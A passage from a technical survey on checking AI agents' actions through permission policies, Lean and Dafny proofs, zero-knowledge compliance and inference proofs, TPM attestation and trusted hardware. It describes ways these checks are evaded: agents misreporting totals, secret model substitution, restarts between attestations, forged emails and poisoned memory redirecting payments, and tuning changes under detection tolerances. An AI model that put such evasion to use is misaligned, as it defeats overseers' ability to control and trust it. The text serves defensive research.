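Most systems that restrict agents instead use a permission policy, a fixed set of rules that say which calls may run. A program applies the rules, and the agent proves nothing. But the rules protect the budget only if every call they permit is safe, which their author must establish in advance. Ciliberto and colleagues compare the problem to a self-driving car. It is easy to say that the car must not crash, but much harder to list every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering would lead to a crash.

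Under a proof-carrying contract, the author writes down what must remain true and how the tools behave. The Airlock derives the condition for each call, and the agent shows that its call meets that condition. This may not reduce the total work, but the agent does the part that depends on the situation, and only for situations that arise.

Fixed rules can also forbid too much. A policy for the travel contract could allow up to 600 euros for each of the three nights. That is safe because the total could never exceed 1,800 euros, but it forbids a trip that costs 900 euros for the first night and 500 for each of the others, which is within the budget at 1,900 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their obligation is the least restrictive condition possible, meaning that, given the same models and the same view, every safe rule permits only calls whose obligation is true. They also prove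 that if no program can decide all of a contract's obligations, every safe rule that a program can apply must reject some safe calls.

These results matter less for simple contracts. For the travel budget, a competent author would replace the nightly limit with a rule that allows a booking if the new total is at most 2,000 euros. This rule blocks only bookings that would break the budget, and any program can apply it. In the illustrative proof for the Aurora booking, Lean goes through the hotel's possible responses and computes whether the clauses hold in each, so the Airlock could have done the calculation without the agent's help. The bookkeeping company's budget and payee list are just as simple. Proofs from the agent become worthwhile when a clause needs reasoning that no fixed procedure can do, or when the tools can affect the records in so many ways that a rule's author would probably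 miss a case.

For simple rules, the proving can be done once, before the agent starts. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people write a permission policy in Lean and a program evaluates it for each call. Lean checks a proof that this program always gives the answer the policy's formal meaning requires. The agent sends ordinary tool calls and never writes a proof. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a contract language simple enough for a program to decide whether each action complies. In both cases, the proof shows that the system enforces the rules as written. Showing that the rules are enough to prevent harm takes a separate argument, which proof-carrying contracts try to make unnecessary.

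### What nobody has measured

Ciliberto and colleagues do not report how long it takes to find or check proofs, or how often agents complete their tasks. They leave such an evaluation to later work, but say it should test whether contracts capture what the parties want, whether agents find proofs before they expire, and whether the system does useful work with acceptable overhead compared with other safeguards. The evaluation should report completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls, since a system that rejects every call would never break a contract.

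An earlier and simpler proposal has the same gap. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) is a design for financial agents in which an AI system called Aristotle translates a firm's policies from English into Lean. Before each trade, Lean tries to prove that the trade satisfies the policies, and a gateway blocks the trade if the proof fails. Unlike the Airlock, this design does not address what might happen while the trade is under way. Rashie and Rashi claim that verification takes about 5 microseconds, but the figure comes from Amazon's Cedar, a different system that evaluates access rules. They identify the translation step as the main weakness, since Lean will enforce a policy even if Aristotle has mistranslated it. They sensibly plan to start deployment in "shadow mode", in which the system only records its verdicts, for comparison with those of human compliance reviewers.

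The closest measurements come from systems that check calls against formal rules without asking the agent for proofs. Sankar and colleagues tested their system with five Qwen AI models on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company.

| | No guard | Guard, refusal only | Guard, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden calls that ran | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |

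Refusals therefore did little harm here, especially when the agent learned which rule it had broken. They did much more harm in a second test, in which attackers tried to make the agents misbehave. The guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had allowed the agents to read records but not change them, so the guard also blocked legitimate tasks that required a change. The success rate on legitimate telecoms tasks, which required no changes, stayed the same.

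The same study provides some evidence about how long proofs might take. When the guard refuses a call, Lean can search for a similar call and prove that the policy allows it. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent asks to spend 70 more, Lean can return a call that spends 40. Among 252 refusals caused by the values in a call, the search repaired 88, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded refusals rather than during live tasks, but the result still supports the view that proofs about budgets and similar limits are quick to find. It provides little evidence about clauses with hidden information or long chains of reasoning, where proof-carrying contracts have most to offer.

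Agents that run out of options, like the one with 100 euros left for its third night, may need to plan ahead. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan before it uses any tools, and Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks it. In the paper's example, the agent's first plan cancels an airline booking without checking whether the passenger has already taken one of the flights. Dafny finds the omission, and the agent repairs the plan. A separate monitor then checks each call, because the agent may depart from its plan. On 207 tasks with four AI models, the system broke none of its formal rules, while the best alternative reached 93% compliance. It also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternatives. An agent under a proof-carrying contract could also write a plan first, since doing so does not weaken the Airlock's check.

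These results don't include the work of writing the rules. Sankar and colleagues needed 583 lines of Lean for 45 rules covering 43 tools, which an AI system drafted and people reviewed and corrected. A proof-carrying contract would also need a model of everything each tool can do. Ciliberto and colleagues hope to reuse this work across contracts by packaging tools with their models and proofs, so that a payment module written once could serve contracts with different budgets. They prove that two such modules keep their guarantees when combined, as long as neither changes the other in ways its model leaves out.

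## Short cryptographic proofs and zero knowledge

The Airlock can check a booking because it can read the amount spent, the hotel's rating and every other record the contract mentions. Anyone else checking the booking has to see the same records or trust the machine that runs the Airlock. A succinct proof can make both unnecessary. It is a short piece of cryptographic evidence that a condition holds or that a computation ran correctly, and a verifier can check it without redoing the work. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the relying party learns nothing from it except that the claim is true.

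Supporters of this approach want evidence that rests on mathematics, so that nobody has to trust a chip maker or hand over private data. Protected hardware adds much less overhead, but its signature is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's design and keys. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, argues that a cryptographic proof is the only way to verify a model's computation that relies solely on cryptographic assumptions and that anyone can check at any later time.

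An agent could use succinct proofs to show that an action satisfied a rule or, separately, that a particular model produced a particular output.

### Turning a policy into a polynomial

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent attach a succinct proof of compliance to an action before anyone carries it out. Proof systems of this kind work on polynomials, so the policy must become one. Gabbay gives a translation in which zero means true and any positive number means false:

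- "*x* equals *y*" becomes (*x* − *y*)², which is zero only when the two are equal.
- "*A* and *B*" becomes the sum of their polynomials. Neither can be negative, so the sum is zero only when both are.
- "*A* or *B*" becomes the product, which is zero when at least one of them is.
- A range check, such as "*x* is at most 2,000", is 0 if it holds and 1 if it does not.

For the overnight payment, number the payees and suppose that the company has approved payees 3, 5 and 8. As before, *s* is the amount already spent, *a* the new payment and *p* the payee, and let *t* be the new total. The policy is that *t* = *s* + *a*, that *t* ≤ 2,000, and that *p* = 3 or *p* = 5 or *p* = 8. It becomes

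(*s* + *a* − *t*)² + *R*(*t*) + (*p* − 3)² (*p* − 5)² (*p* − 8)²,

where *R*(*t*) is the range check. The supplier is payee 5. For the 900-euro payment the formula gives

(600 + 900 − 1,500)² + 0 + 2² × 0² × (−3)² = 0,

so the payment complies. If the agent sends the same amount to payee 6, who is not on the list, the result is

(600 + 900 − 1,500)² + 0 + 3² × 1² × (−2)² = 36,

and the payment breaks the policy. If 1,300 euros had already gone out, the payment to the supplier would bring the total to 2,200 and the range check would contribute 1. An agent that tried to hide this by giving the total as 2,000 would get (2,200 − 2,000)² = 40,000 from the first term.

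Gabbay defines the range check as 0 or 1, but a working proof system needs equations for it. A common method is to write the unspent amount in binary. After the supplier's payment, 500 euros remain, which is 00111110100 in eleven digits. The equation *b* × (*b* − 1) = 0 forces each digit *b* to be 0 or 1. If the agent has overspent by 200 euros, the unspent amount is −200, and no string of eleven binary digits equals that.

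The translation also needs care because most proof systems calculate modulo a prime number, so numbers wrap round to zero when they reach it. Modulo 13, for example, 2² + 3² is zero, so two broken conditions could add up to zero, which counts as "true". Gabbay suggests using proof systems that work with whole numbers, such as Zinc. Another standard remedy is to multiply each condition by its own random number before adding. Large values cause a similar problem. In Solberg's system, which uses the prime 2,130,706,433, a payment of exactly that many euros would count as zero. Solberg therefore attaches bounds to every equation to keep both sides below the prime.

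### A whole night of payments

Because the budget depends on every payment so far, a certificate may need to cover the whole night. *No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) proposes that an agent submit its whole intended sequence of actions for certification, and that the system halt if what actually happens differs from that sequence.

Gabbay's logic can express rules about a sequence, because "for every entry in this table" becomes a sum over the entries. Entries can also refer to each other. In Gabbay's main example, a table of powers, the entry for 2² = 4 must point to an entry for 2¹ = 2, which must point to one for 2⁰ = 1. A table that contains only 2² = 4 is correct but fails the check because the earlier steps are missing. A payment ledger could work the same way. An entry with a running total of 1,500 euros, for example, would have to point to an earlier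 entry with a total of 600, and so on back to zero. An agent could not then make up a starting total, but it could still leave out a payment and add up the rest correctly.

Liu Yanglet and colleagues also note that a payment order can look valid even when the payee's account has changed or the approval is out of date. Each condition would add a term to the sum, as long as somebody records the facts it depends on.

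### What the short proof adds

The company's owner could put four numbers into the formula and check whether the result is zero. A succinct proof is useful when there are too many numbers to go through or when the person checking isn't allowed to see them.

1. The prover, which may be the agent or a program working for it, arranges all the numbers in a table. It publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the table without showing it.
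2. The rules become equations between polynomials that run through the numbers in the table.
3. The verifier picks a random point, and the prover gives the polynomials' values there, with evidence that they match the commitment.
4. The verifier checks that the equations hold at that point.

One point is enough because two different polynomials of degree at most 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points. Solberg's system draws most of its random points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false equation of that degree would pass the check less than once in 2¹¹⁴ attempts. Other steps add to the risk, and Solberg puts the figure for the whole protocol at 2⁻¹⁰³. In practice, a hash of everything the prover has sent so far determines the "random" point, so the prover can't choose it and the owner doesn't have to take part while the agent makes the proof.

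Unlike a formal proof, a succinct proof can exist for a false statement. Security depends on nobody being able to find such a proof, which would take extraordinary luck or a weakness in the cryptography.

Gabbay's certificate contains the proof, the action and the public data needed to check the proof. It also includes identifiers for the policy, the compiler version that translated it and the proof system's settings. The receiving system refuses the action if the check fails. The certificate covers less than a proof under a proof-carrying contract, because "for every" ranges only over the entries of a finite table. To cover everything the bank might answer, whoever writes the policy would have to put those answers in the table.

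### What zero knowledge hides

The supplier might want to know that the agent has authority to commit the company to 900 euros. If the agent showed the supplier the policy, the supplier would learn that the limit is 2,000 euros and might raise its prices. With a zero-knowledge proof, the agent can show that the order is within the limit without revealing the limit, the other payments or the names of the other payees. An outside auditor could check a year of payments without seeing the amounts.

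This is possible because the prover mixes random numbers into its polynomials. Suppose it wants to hide the amount 900. It picks a random number *r* and uses the line 900 + *rx*, calculated modulo a large prime. If the verifier asks for the value at *x* = 7, it gets 900 + 7*r*. For every other amount, exactly one *r* would have given the same answer, so the verifier learns nothing about the amount. Real systems reveal more than one value and add enough extra randomness to match.

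A short proof is not guaranteed to hide any information unless its designers build in that protection. Solberg's proofs reveal some values calculated from the model they are about, and about 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct a secret model.

Formally, Gabbay's proof shows only that some private data satisfying the policy exists. If nothing connects the hidden amount to the payment order, an agent can prove that 900 euros is within the budget and send 9,000. It can also use a limit of a million if the hidden limit isn't fixed. To prevent this, the company would need to sign a commitment to its limit and payee list beforehand, and the bank would need to check that the amount in the order matches the amount in the proof.

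Gabbay states that a certificate does not show that the policy was well chosen or that the compiler has no bugs. If a compiler bug dropped the payee term from the formula above, the payment to payee 6 would score zero and get a valid certificate.

Gabbay reports no proving times and leaves benchmarks to future work. Proving compliance with a rule about budgets and payees should take much less computation than proving what a language model did, because checking the rule takes only a handful of operations.

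### Proving which model answered

A company that pays for a bookkeeping agent built on a particular model can't tell from the agent's replies whether that model wrote them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* notes a related problem for auditors, which is that the results of an outside evaluation may no longer be valid if the developer has since modified the model.

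In zero-knowledge machine learning, the provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. With each reply, it proves that these weights, applied to the prompt, give that output. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which is easy to write as polynomials because each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. For steps that are awkward to write this way, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

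The proof has to account for every intermediate value, so it takes a lot of computation. Solberg's proof for a text of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) involves about 108 billion table lookups. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) add that AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic modulo a prime.

The computing needed to produce these proofs has nevertheless fallen quickly. In 2025 a system called zkGPT took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor to prove one run of GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. An earlier system, zkLLM, handled models of up to 13 billion parameters (weights) and needed 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens at that size, according to Xia and colleagues. In November 2026 Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion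 parameters, the most in any of these tests, but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Solberg published Sable the same month.

| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | one run | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 345.7 MiB | 40 s |
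| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens | about 9 s each, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17 s |

Each system used a single graphics processor for proving, but the processors were of different kinds. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) gives the FlashProve figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, except for the proving time, which is derived from the reported rate of about 110 tokens a second.

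Producing these proofs is still much slower than simply running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own software for running the same model, and about 90 times as long as a faster standard setup. FlashProve's overhead was about 72 times per processor, and 94 times under the heaviest load. In June 2026, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) called such systems early-stage infrastructure that could not yet replace ordinary high-volume serving. The overheads measured since then support that assessment for providers that want to prove every reply.

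Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which looks reasonable for evidence about a 900-euro payment, and a provider could make proofs only for disputed replies. The length of the text may be a bigger obstacle. Sable ran out of memory at 32,000 tokens, and an agent that works through a folder of invoices and emails can easily read more than that.

### What a proof of inference covers

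These proofs cover a slightly modified version of the model that the developer trained. Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds as it goes, but the proof needs a function that gives exactly one answer. Solberg and FlashProve both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Solberg's versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. An auditor relying on such a proof should evaluate the whole-number version, since test results for the original may not carry over.

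In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) is trying to remove this restriction and prove replies from models served in the usual way. So far Song has reported small demonstrations, including one on a 0.6-billion-parameter model in which the proof took 450 seconds.

The proofs also differ in how much of a reply they cover. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks a single token, the most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. A reply that someone has cut short still passes, which could matter if the missing end was "but wait for the owner to confirm". A Sable proof covers every token the model generated, the point at which it stopped and any random choices it made.

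FlashProve hides the model's weights and Sable does not, so Sable currently suits models whose weights are already public. The FlashProve team also used Lean to prove that its protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

Even a perfect proof of inference shows only that the promised model produced a text from a given prompt. If the prompt contains a forged invoice or an attacker's instructions and the model outputs a decision to pay, the proof will still be valid. The proof also doesn't cover the software that turns the model's output into a payment order, and that software could send an order that doesn't match the output.

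### Running the model again

A reply can be checked with much less computation by giving the same prompt to the same model on another machine and comparing the results. This takes about as much computation as producing the reply did. Several providers can also run the same job, with a referee who steps in only when their answers differ. Xia and colleagues note that this needs just one honest provider in the group. However, whoever repeats the work needs an incentive to do it. *VeriLLM* (2025) points to the "verifier's dilemma", in which a checker can save money by approving everything if checking is expensive and almost every answer is right.

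Repeating a run exactly is also hard. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random. If it gives "approve" a probability of 0.70 and "hold" 0.30, a second run may hold a payment that the first approved. Recording the random choices helps, but Sokolov points out that the initial seed is enough only if the random number generator restarts from it using a known algorithm. Otherwise, someone has to record the generator's state when the reply began.

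Even without randomness, the order of additions can change the result. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 after rounding, and adding another 1 does the same. If the machine adds the two 1s first, it gets 2,048 + 2 = 2,050. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the reply may then be completely different.

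One solution is to fix the order of every sum, which slows the computation somewhat, or to use whole numbers as Sable does. Another is to accept results that are close. In *TOPLOC*, the provider stores a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same model recalculates the values and compares them, allowing for small differences. This is faster than the original run because the checker already has the whole text and does not have to produce it one token at a time. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. But its guarantee is statistical, and an operator who knew the tolerance might find a change small enough to fit within it.

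*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the provider commit to all the intermediate values and then open only a small sample for checking. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to make a proof for the same model. Its proof is larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 MB, and the sample could miss a small enough alteration.

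These methods all expose something that a zero-knowledge proof would keep private. Re-running the model requires its weights and the full prompt, which for the bookkeeping agent includes the company's invoices. The sampled proofs contain pieces of the weights. If the model is open-weight, the company could hire an auditor to re-run it. If the weights are secret, only the model's owner can repeat the run, so the company would need a proof like FlashProve's or evidence from the hardware.

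## What a TPM can attest about an agent

One source of hardware evidence is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip in most recent PCs and many servers. With remote attestation, the bookkeeping service's server uses its TPM to send the company a signed report of the software the server has loaded.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. The firmware, which comes with the machine, loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before handing over control. A malicious bootloader can't keep its hash out of the TPM, because the firmware sends the hash before the bootloader runs. Nothing measures the first stage, so someone, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for it.

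Measured boot lets any software run and leaves whoever reads the report to judge it. A related feature, secure boot, refuses to start unapproved software. In *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004) preferred measured boot for remote checks because each relying party may have its own requirements for the same machine.

The TPM keeps the measurements in platform configuration registers. A restart resets these to zero, and no command can set one to a chosen value. Each new measurement changes the register by a fixed rule:

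new value = hash(old value joined with new measurement)

A simplified example with two-digit numbers shows the effect. Instead of computing a real hash, we write the old value and the new measurement side by side as one number, divide it by 97 and keep the remainder. Suppose the server loads a kernel whose measurement is 41, a spending check whose measurement is 26 and an agent program whose measurement is 73.

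1. The register starts at 00. Joining 00 and 41 gives 0041, which leaves 41.
2. Joining 41 and 26 gives 4126, which leaves 52.
3. Joining 52 and 73 gives 5273, which leaves 35.

The final value changes if the service alters the spending check or starts the agent before the check, which would let the agent briefly act unchecked.

| What the server loads | After first component | After second | Final value |
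|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, spending check, agent | 41 | 52 | 35 |
| Kernel, altered check (measures 27), agent | 41 | 53 | 38 |
| Kernel, agent, spending check | 41 | 2 | 32 |

With this simplified rule, the service could cover up the altered check by sending the TPM an extra "measurement" of 18, since 3818 leaves a remainder of 35, the honest value. A real hash function makes it infeasible in practice to find such a measurement.

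### Checking a quote

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give standard names to the parties in remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published the document as RFC 9334. In the bookkeeping example, the roles could be as follows:

- The attester is the service's server, which produces the evidence.
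- The verifier is an audit firm that checks the evidence and issues a result.
- The relying party is the company, or its bank, which uses the result to decide whether to accept a payment order.
- The endorser is the TPM's manufacturer, which vouches that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
- The reference value provider is the publisher of the agent software, which supplies the expected hashes.

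One organisation can fill several roles. A company with the necessary skills could be its own verifier, for example. The check then works like this:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce.
2. The TPM signs its register values together with the nonce, using a private key that never leaves the chip unencrypted. The signed report is called a quote.
3. The server returns the quote and a log of every measured component.
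4. The verifier checks the key's certificate, the signature and the nonce.
5. The verifier repeats the register update for each entry in the log, starting from zero, and compares the result with the quote.
6. The verifier looks up each hash in its list of reference values.

The service can edit the log, but the edited log won't match the quote. If the service ran the altered spending check but listed the unaltered one, the log would give 35 and the quote would give 38.

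An unknown hash may come from an attack or a routine update, so somebody has to keep the reference values current and remove old versions once people find flaws in them. Researchers objected as early as 2004 that a matching hash does not show good behaviour.

If every check succeeds, the verifier can conclude that these components were loaded, in this order, on the machine with this TPM, between its last restart and the signing of the quote. This assumes that nobody has forged the quote, and that the firmware, bootloader and kernel reported their measurements accurately, since the TPM does not collect measurements itself. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the security guide for an open-source attestation system, warns that any program on the machine can add entries to the end of the log. But it can't erase earlier entries, so it can't hide the one recording that it was loaded.

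A TPM's certificate identifies the chip, not the computer around it, so the verifier needs another record that connects the two. On a rented virtual machine, the TPM is often software that the cloud provider runs. According to Keylime, the verifier must then effectively trust the provider's whole infrastructure.

### Measuring programs as they start

The original TPM standards covered only the boot process. Sailer and colleagues modified Linux to keep measuring after boot. Their kernel hashed each program, shared library and kernel module before it ran, added the hash to a log, and updated a TPM register. Linux's current Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) descends from this work.

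In a test attack, a rootkit (a set of tools that hides an intruder) replaced the system's logging program. The measurement list already had an entry for the original program, and after the attack it gained a second entry with the same name but a different hash.

The measurements took little time. Measuring a new file took about 5 milliseconds, nearly all of it for the TPM update. In more than 99.9% of cases the kernel already had the file's hash, and the check added less than a tenth of a microsecond. A typical web server accumulated about 250 entries and a workstation about 500, few enough for a verifier to compare each with a reference value.

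Scripts are harder to cover because the kernel can tell when it is loading a compiled program, but an interpreter reads a script as an ordinary file. Sailer and colleagues changed the bash shell to request a measurement of each script before running it, and noted that other interpreters would need similar changes. Many AI agents are written in Python, so a log could contain the hash of an approved Python interpreter but nothing about the agent code it ran.

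Keylime, which began at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, repeats these checks for as long as a machine is running. A small program on the server collects the logs and requests quotes from the TPM, and a verifier elsewhere requests fresh quotes at a set interval. Red Hat's *Deploying Keylime for runtime monitoring* gives an example in which the verifier finds 781 good entries and one script, bad-script.sh, that is not on the list of allowed files, so the machine fails attestation. Keylime can then notify other systems, so a payment gateway could stop accepting orders from the server. Keylime's documentation (2026) also describes an experimental mode in which the server contacts the verifier instead of waiting for a request.

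### Changes after the check

Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine can always change as soon as it has sent a quote, and that a verifier can only limit the age of the evidence it accepts. The nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the measurements in the quote may date from a restart weeks earlier.

Suppose the verifier checks the bookkeeping server at 2:55 and again at 3:05, and the agent makes its payment at 3:00. Both quotes pass verification, but the service could still have restarted the server at 2:56 with an altered agent, made the payment, and restarted it at 3:02 with the promised software. The restart clears the registers, so the second list of measurements can be identical to the first.

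Sailer and colleagues proposed a solution that uses a counter in the TPM which can only increase. The firmware raises it at every restart, and the kernel includes its value in the measurement list. The verifier then requires the 2:55 list to be the opening part of the 3:05 list. If the server restarted in between, the counter values differ and the check fails. If it did not restart, anything it loaded in between appears in the second list. This exposes the altered agent after the payment, but it doesn't stop the payment. The verifier also has to establish that the payment came from the server that it checked, for example by linking the TPM's certificate to the one that secures the server's connection. (Another option is to include the hash of an action record in the quote.)

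A file can also change after the kernel hashes it but before a program reads it. Linux blocks changes to a compiled program while it runs, but not to a script. The 2004 system watched for attempts to write to a measured file that was still in use. When it detected one, it updated the TPM register with a random number and discarded the number, so that no log could match the register until the next restart. Keylime has a setting for ignoring this kind of error, which a relying party should ask about.

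Some attacks load no new file, so the register keeps its old value. For example, an attacker can exploit a bug in an approved program and change its memory while it runs. Sailer and colleagues explicitly assumed that the hash of a program's code is enough to describe its behaviour.

### Which parts of an agent to measure

An agent's behaviour depends on much more than its executable files. At least four components deserve a measurement:

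- **Model weights.** To Linux, these are data and not a program, so the software that loads them normally has to request the measurement. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Hashing that much would have taken 13 minutes at the speed Sailer and colleagues measured in 2004. Current processors are much faster, and the server only has to do it when it loads the model.
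- **Surrounding software.** This includes the code that builds the prompt, turns the model's output into tool calls and carries them out, as well as settings such as how much randomness the model uses.
- **System prompt.** This is the operator's standing instructions to the model. An added sentence that favours one supplier would change the hash.
- **Tool definitions.** The model reads a description of each tool, so a changed description can mislead it even if the tool's code is the same. Both need measuring.

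The company's payee list and spending limit are also fixed files that a server can measure, although each approved change to them requires a new reference value.

Sokolov tested the idea for model weights on an emulated TPM, with a made-up hash in one register in place of a model's. The verifier accepted the expected hash, reported a mismatch when Sokolov substituted another, and rejected an old quote sent in response to a new nonce. The experiment shows that existing TPM commands are sufficient, though Sokolov did not hash a real model. Sokolov adds that not every operator currently measures the model.

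System prompts are less stable than weights. *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes a runtime from Amazon that assembles an agent's system prompt from three layers when the agent starts. One layer contains instruction and memory files, and the agent may edit its own copy of them. The runtime then adds model-specific notes to each request. The hash of the complete prompt could therefore differ between two honest runs. A verifier could instead check the fixed layers and the program that combines them against reference values, but it would have none for the agent's edits.

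### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain's *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) implements checks of this kind for agents that send requests to other organisations. Before an agent's model runs, ATI compares the model, one selected tool and the hash of the system prompt with approved versions. Nguyen and Husain tested it in a simulation with five AI models and several wordings of each attack.

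| Attack | Stopped before adding these checks | Stopped after adding them |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Editing the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
| Hiding instructions in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

The perfect scores are weak evidence of security against a dishonest operator. The simulation used no TPM. The checks were simple comparisons that ran inside the same process as the agent, and only once, when a request first arrived. The attack changed a value and the check compared that value, so a missed change would have been surprising. Some of the tested models, such as GPT-4o-mini, have secret weights, so the check can only have compared their names.

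The 0% is more informative because the substitute model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the work and nothing in its behaviour revealed the switch. An organisation that relies on noticing odd behaviour would probably miss such a change, but even a basic comparison detects it if the report is accurate.

Nguyen and Husain also released a software package in which each request carries a signed report of the caller's model, tools and prompt. The caller's machine produces the report, so an operator who controls that machine can falsify it. Nguyen and Husain suggest using a TPM or a trusted execution environment to prevent this, but have not built either into the software.

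### What escapes measurement

Many agents send their prompts to a model on another company's servers. In that case, the bookkeeping service's TPM can attest to the software that sends the request, including the model name it specifies, but not to which model answers. To prove which model answered, the model's provider would have to attest its own machines or supply a proof of inference.

Measurement also doesn't help with the invoices, emails and tool results the agent reads as it works. A server could hash every email, but nobody could say in advance which hashes are good. Sailer and colleagues reached the same conclusion about a web server that sells books. Customers' requests and the order database affect what the server does, but a verifier cannot predict their correct values. This is why ATI's checks made no difference to instructions hidden in data. An agent that follows a forged email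 has the same weights, software, prompt and tools as one that ignores it.

Stored memory can make such an attack last. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that some agents keep notes between sessions and take in content from emails and web pages. Suppose a forged email on Monday leads the bookkeeping agent to note that a supplier has a new bank account. On Friday the server restarts and every measurement matches its reference value. The agent then reads its note and sends 900 euros to the wrong account.

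Agents may also write tools for themselves. In L3M, an agent that keeps repeating the same steps can turn them into a program and then call it as a tool. A measurement at start-up misses this program. If the system measures it later, the log contains a hash for which nobody has a reference value. The verifier must then either reject an agent for doing ordinary work or accept code that nobody has reviewed.

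In the system Eisenach and colleagues describe, the runtime checks each such program before admitting it and gives it no permission that the agent doesn't already have. A verifier could therefore measure the runtime that enforces this limit and leave the individual tools unmeasured. The same approach suits the company's payment gateway. Its program is small and rarely changes, so a reference value for it stays valid for a long time. A matching hash shows that the server loaded the promised spending check, even if the agent has since read a forged email or written a new tool.

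## Running the guardrail inside protected hardware

A TPM can report that a server loaded the promised spending check, but the bookkeeping service's administrator could still change the check in memory while it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to prevent this, and it can also report which program it is protecting.

Supporters of this approach, known in the cloud as confidential computing, argue that it serves both the company that wants to know a safety check ran and the agent's developer, who wants to keep the system prompt secret from competitors. Jin and colleagues add that when an agent works across several platforms, there may be no auditor everyone trusts. With a TEE, the developer can publish the guardrail, keep the rest of the agent private, and give users a signed report that the guardrail ran.

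### How a TEE isolates a program

Cloud providers usually divide each server into virtual machines, using software called a hypervisor. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that anyone who controls the hypervisor can read an agent's data and bypass its guardrails, however well the developer wrote them. In a typical trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the protected program's memory and blocks the hypervisor and the host's operating system from reading it.

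TEEs differ in how much they enclose. Intel SGX protects selected parts of an application in an area called an enclave. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which makes it easier to move an existing agent inside but adds more software that has to be trusted. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are small virtual machines isolated by Amazon's own hypervisor, so their users have to trust Amazon.

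A TEE reports on a program as follows:

1. When the program loads, the TEE hashes it to produce a measurement.
2. The running program can request a report and supply a short piece of data to include in it.
3. The TEE signs the measurement and the data with a key that the operator can't read. A chain of certificates links this key to the manufacturer or cloud provider.
4. The relying party checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value, as it would for a TPM's quote.

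The hardware does not check whether the data supplied in step 2 is true. The relying party can believe the data only after reading the program's source code, or trusting someone who has. If the code always supplies a hash of the real input and output, a report with that program's measurement contains the right hash. An operator could write another program that supplies false data, but that program would have a different measurement.

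### Tying a report to one response

Proof-of-Guardrail, Jin and colleagues' system, uses this data field to link a guardrail to a particular response. The guardrail is part of a public wrapper program, which controls all of the private agent's inputs and outputs.

1. The developer loads the wrapper into the TEE, which computes its measurement *m*.
2. The developer then loads the agent. The measurement does not cover the agent, so the developer can keep it secret and change it freely.
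3. A user sends a message *x*. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response *r*.
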